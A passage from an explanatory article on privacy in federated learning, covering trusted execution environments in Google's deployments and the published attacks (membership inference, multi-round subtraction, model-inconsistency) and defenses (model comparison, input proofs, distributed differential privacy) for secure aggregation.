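These protocols limit what the server can learn, but users still cannot see which program it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor, can prove to outsiders which program it is running, a process called attestation. Phones can then encrypt their data so that only an approved program can read it.

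*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which sets out Google's design, gives two reasons for using TEEs. Models trained with distributed differential privacy had not matched the best models trained with noise added centrally. Cryptographic secure aggregation also remained vulnerable to servers that invent clients.

In Google's design, each upload comes with a policy that lists the permitted computations. A key service, which also runs in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to programs whose attestation matches the policy. According to the project's public code repository, *Confidential Federated Compute*, the service keeps these keys only in memory, so if it restarts and loses them, nobody can read the uploaded data again.

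Google has used this approach to find new words that Gboard users type. According to InfoQ (2025), phones encrypt the relevant data, and a program inside a TEE counts the words, adds noise, and then picks out the frequent ones. A public log records the software so that outsiders can audit it. Google reports finding 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

TEEs can also run computations other than addition. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that sorts transcripts from the Pixel Recorder app into categories, such as reminders or business meetings, before counting them. Only users who have opted in contribute transcripts.

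But the program in the TEE decrypts each person's data, so privacy depends on the hardware. In a Google post, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), Gascón and Raykova warn that researchers regularly discover side channels, which let attackers infer secrets from clues such as timing or memory access, and they expect more to be found. Cryptographic protocols do not have this weakness, but Google's two earlier generations of secure aggregation had seen limited use because phones had to stay online for several rounds.

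They therefore combine the two methods in a design for SafetyCore, an Android service that supports on-device safety features such as protection from unwanted content. Google wants to measure how well its detection models work without seeing the content that triggered an alert. Each phone sends one message, encrypted with a lattice-based scheme. The server adds up the messages inside a TEE, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with noise added for differential privacy. Nobody decrypts an individual phone's data, even inside the TEE, so a side-channel attack on the hardware alone would not expose it. Attestation lets outsiders check that the server runs the published protocol.

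The design closely resembles Willow, and all five of Willow's authors contributed to the work, but Gascón and Raykova do not name the protocol. They also leave it unclear whether SafetyCore had started using the system by May 2026, since they write that they are "using" it to improve classifier accuracy but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it.

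## Checking what the server can still learn

The security proofs for secure aggregation take the clients' vectors as given and allow the server to learn their sum. A deployed system can therefore meet its proven guarantee and still expose people's private data. Evaluators should check what a single sum reveals, what many sums reveal together, whether all clients train the same model, and whether the vectors they submit are valid.

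### Does a single sum reveal someone?

Adding an update to hundreds of others hides any single entry well. But an update has thousands or millions of entries, and a server checking for a particular update can combine weak evidence from all of them.

In *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) tested whether a server can use the sum for membership inference, which means finding out whether particular data went into training. In their version, an honest-but-curious server gets one sum and two candidate updates, and must guess which one a certain client submitted. There were between 60 and 90 clients, each training a one-layer network with 210 parameters (for census records) or 7,850 (for handwritten digits). The server first simulated training on similar data to learn what the other clients' updates usually add up to. It then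 subtracted each candidate from the sum and checked which remainder looked more plausible.

With the 210-parameter model, the server could keep its rates of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the first candidate both as low as 0.5%. It did even better with the larger model, and raising the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference.

The reason is that the other clients' updates act like random noise, and there are too few clients to produce enough of it. If the server makes both kinds of error equally often, its error rate is about

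Φ(−Δ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the distance between the two candidates, measured relative to the noise. Ngo and colleagues show that if updates can be any vector up to a certain size, Δ for the worst pair is at least 2√(d/n), for d parameters and n other clients. Keeping Δ down to 1, so that the server is wrong 31% of the time, would take at least four other clients per parameter. That is 840 clients for the smallest model here and four million for a model with a million parameters.

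This result is a worst case, because the experimenters gave the server two exact candidates and picked the pair that was easiest to tell apart. A real server would seldom have such candidates. The result rules out a guarantee that covers every client, but it does not show that a server can read a typical client's data from a sum.

For the average case, Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, used mutual information, the number of bits that the sum reveals about one client's update. For one round with N clients, each taking a single training step on B examples, they proved that

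leakage ≤ C·d\* / ((N − 1)·B) + (d\*/2)·log(N / (N − 1))

Here C depends on how the gradients are distributed, and d\* is the number of independent directions in which they vary, which can be much smaller than the number of parameters. Both terms shrink roughly as 1/N, so doubling the number of clients about halves the bound. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its assumptions about gradients exclude many common neural networks.

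Elkordy and colleagues also estimated from experiments that, with more than 20 clients, a round revealed less than 2% of the information in a client's batch of 32 handwritten digits and less than 5% for a batch of 32 small color photos. Five percent of a 32-image batch is as much information as 1.6 whole images, so a low average is compatible with the finding of Ngo and colleagues that some clients are badly exposed. Larger groups reduce the average leakage, but protecting the most unusual client requires added noise.

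An operator can also test a result before releasing it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes such a test for institutions that jointly analyze immune cells. The test measures how closely the summary to be released fits each donor, because a summary tends to fit donors whose data went into it better than outsiders. If this measure separates the two groups no better than chance, the test has found no leakage.

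### Do repeated rounds reveal someone?

Suppose clients A, B and C again hold 5, 7 and 9. In one round all three take part, and the server learns the sum, 21. In the next round only A and B take part, and the server learns 12. It subtracts 12 from 21 and gets 9, which is C's input, even though secure aggregation worked correctly in both rounds.

This subtraction is exact only if the inputs stay the same between rounds, as they might for a count that a phone reports every day. In training they change, because each round starts from a new model and a client may use different examples. If A and B submit 6 and 8 in the second round, the server gets 21 − 14 = 7, a rough estimate of C's 9.

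The server normally knows who took part in each round, so every sum gives it another equation, and it can estimate each client's average update by linear regression. Over many rounds, the errors in these estimates start to average out. Lam and colleagues published an attack of this kind in 2021. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) improved it by estimating one score per client instead of a whole update.

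To find out which clients have a certain image, the server trains a simple test on similar data of its own. The test gives an update a score that tends to differ depending on whether the image was in the training data. Because the test is linear, applying it to a sum of updates gives the sum of the clients' scores. The server then works out which clients most probably have the image.

In the experiments, 50 clients, five of which had the image, trained for 300 rounds, with ten taking part in each. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 100% only if the server identifies all five clients and no others. The score peaked at 79% in one setting and 86% in another. The server follows the protocol throughout, so the clients see nothing unusual.

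The attack needed about twice as many rounds as clients, and it became less accurate with more clients or more data per client. Each client took part about 60 times. In the Gboard runs with secure aggregation, no phone contributed more than four times and every round had at least 6,500 clients, so the server had far too few equations for this attack. A few dozen hospitals that train together for hundreds of rounds are much more exposed.

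Operators can limit how often each client takes part. Elkordy and colleagues found that leakage grew in proportion to the number of rounds, so they also recommend more training on the device between aggregations. In their test with handwritten digits, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy with about half the total leakage of a method that aggregates after every training step. Operators can also keep clients in fixed groups. If A and B always take part together, the server can't separate their updates by subtracting one round's total from another's, though this protection can fail if one of them drops out.

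Operators need to set such limits in advance, because passive attacks are hard to catch. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) reports a test that used slow responses to identify participants who secretly analyze what they receive. When network delays varied realistically, the test either raised false alarms or missed the attacker.

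### Does every client get the same model?

A malicious server has a more direct method, because it chooses the model from which each client computes its update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that the server can isolate one client's update by sending the other clients a different model.

Many neural networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero unless their input is positive. If the server sets the parameters so that the input is never positive, these units output zero for any data, and the gradient is zero. Suppose the server sends such a model to A and B and the real model to C. A and B train as instructed and submit updates of zero, so the sum the server receives is C's update.

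This works with any number of clients, and a high threshold or registered keys don't prevent it. It would succeed even if an ideal trusted party did the adding, because that party would correctly add the vectors it received.

A and B could notice that their updates are entirely zero, so Pasquini and colleagues also designed a subtler attack to find out whether C has a particular image. The server prepares C's model so that a few parameters, as few as two, receive a gradient only if the image is in C's training batch. It prepares the other clients' models so that these parameters never receive one. The server then checks whether the sum of the clients' gradients for these parameters is zero. In tests on an image-recognition network, the attack was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and over 96% of the time in the worst setting. Other clients would struggle to notice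 it, since many gradients are zero in normal training too.

Clients can rule out both attacks by making sure that they all have the same model. Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways, which both rely on registered keys:

- **Compare models.** Each client signs a short fingerprint of the model it received, and the server passes the signed fingerprints to the other clients. Anyone who sees a mismatch stops. This adds a round of messages, unless the clients do it while they exchange keys.
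- **Tie the masks to the model.** Each pair of clients computes its pairwise mask from both the shared seed and the model. If their models differ, so do their masks, which then fail to cancel, and the server gets a meaningless result. This needs no extra messages.

Neither method helps if the server sends the same manipulated model to everyone. They also don't suit asynchronous training, in which clients may legitimately work on different versions of the model.

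Clients can also inspect a model before training on it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a detector that checks the parameters for statistical signs of tampering, and argues that such detectors keep these attacks from seriously threatening practical systems. That is reasonable for known attacks, but a server operator who knows how the detector works could look for changes it misses. Comparing models is safer where it applies, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attack. Both checks run in the client software, which often comes from the same company as the server, so outsiders need a way to inspect that software.

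### Are the inputs valid?

Secure aggregation also hides harmful updates. If C submits 60 instead of 9, the server gets 72 instead of 21 and cannot tell who caused the change. Many defenses against such poisoning compare the individual updates or take their median, which is impossible when the server sees only the sum.

The server can instead require each client to prove that its hidden vector is within a size limit. ACORN, a secure aggregation protocol from 2023, uses zero-knowledge proofs for this. Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou (2026), in *TAPAS*, adapt its techniques for a system with two servers. In the version closest to ACORN, the client first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes its vector without revealing it. It then proves two things about the committed vector:

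- It is the same vector that the client encrypted for aggregation.
- Its size is within the limit, measured either by its largest entry or by its overall length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries).

A single commitment covers the whole vector, and the proof's size grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. The main drawback is that the client must perform many computationally heavy operations in a mathematical group.

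TAPAS also offers lattice-based proofs, which are meant to resist quantum computers and avoid these operations. They are less exact, since a cheating client may exceed the limit by some factor. In standard lattice proofs, this factor grows with the square root of the vector's length. For a vector of 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) entries, that square root is 512. TAPAS splits the vector into blocks and proves each one separately, so the factor depends on the block length instead. With blocks of 1,024 entries, the square root is 32.

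The encryption in TAPAS resembles Willow's, but a second server replaces the committee. Each client sends its encrypted vector to the first server and a short key to the second. The second server adds up the keys and sends only their sum to the first. The clients' privacy depends on the two servers not colluding. For vectors of 2¹⁸ entries, TAPAS was 93 times as fast as Prio and 17.5 times as fast as Elsa, two earlier two-server systems that also check inputs.

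The second server in TAPAS can be a cheap machine, because in most versions its work does not depend on vector length. But in the version that combines ACORN-style proofs with protection against malicious servers, the second server's computation grows with vector length too. TAPAS also derives part of its encryption from the model's parameters, which prevents the attack in which the server sends different models to different clients.

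A size limit stops a client from overwhelming the sum, but it doesn't stop the client from submitting a dishonest update. With a limit of 10, C could not submit 60, but it could submit −9 instead of 9, which would reduce the total from 21 to 3. Kerkouche and colleagues tested their attack on clients that reverse their updates like this and found that the server could often identify them from the sums of many rounds. The leakage that threatens privacy can therefore also help the server detect poisoning, and an operator who reduces it loses some ability to find the clients responsible.

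### Distributed differential privacy

The main remedy for leakage from sums is to have clients add noise before aggregation. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, describe how Google does this for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. Each phone handles its update in several steps:

1. **Clip** the update to a maximum size.
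2. **Scale and rotate** it. A random rotation spreads the update's size more evenly over its entries, so that a few large entries don't dominate.
3. **Round** each entry to a whole number.
4. **Add noise** that also consists of whole numbers.
5. **Aggregate** the noisy updates with secure aggregation.

Rounding must be done carefully because it can make an update larger. If a million entries of 0.1 all rounded up to 1, the update would become ten times as long and need ten times as much noise for the same protection. Google used discrete Gaussian noise and Skellam noise, which is the difference between two random counts.

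In Google's tests, 12 bits per parameter were enough to match the accuracy of models trained with noise added centrally, compared with 26 bits in the 2017 paper's example. The phones also send their performance statistics through secure aggregation, so the server sees neither individual updates nor individual statistics. According to Capano and colleagues, Apple also combines secure aggregation with differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph.

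Hartmann and Kairouz put ε for Smart Text Selection in the hundreds, which is a weak formal guarantee. In the earlier example of someone guessing whether Alice has cancer, an ε of 10 allows a correct guess more than 99.99% of the time, so an ε in the hundreds guarantees almost no protection. Hartmann and Kairouz argue that a finite ε is still useful because it gives engineers a number to improve, and because even a little noise can make training data harder to recover.

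The Secret Sharer test measures how much a model memorizes. Testers plant unusual examples, called canaries, in the training data and check how strongly the finished model favors them over similar examples it has not seen. In one evaluation, even small amounts of noise reduced memorization by more than half on this measure, compared with secure aggregation alone. This is good evidence about the finished model, but the test does not measure what the server could learn from the sum of each round.

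More noise would give a lower ε but a less accurate model. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* reports that, on the public benchmark Texas 100, centrally added noise either reduced accuracy moderately but left some leakage, or stopped the leakage but reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points. This trade-off will differ for other data and models, so an operator should report ε and accuracy together.

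Noise added by clients also protects against some malicious behavior. If a server sends clients different models to isolate one client's update, the sum still contains the noise of all the honest clients. The differential privacy limit therefore still holds, although the server can link the result to that client. Noise added by the server does not give this protection, because a malicious server can leave it out.

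But Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server might get around the guarantee by manipulating the key exchange or by inventing clients that add no noise. If 900 of 1,000 clients were fake, the sum would contain only a tenth of the intended noise variance. The published ε therefore holds only against an honest-but-curious server, unless the operator can show that nearly all the clients are real.
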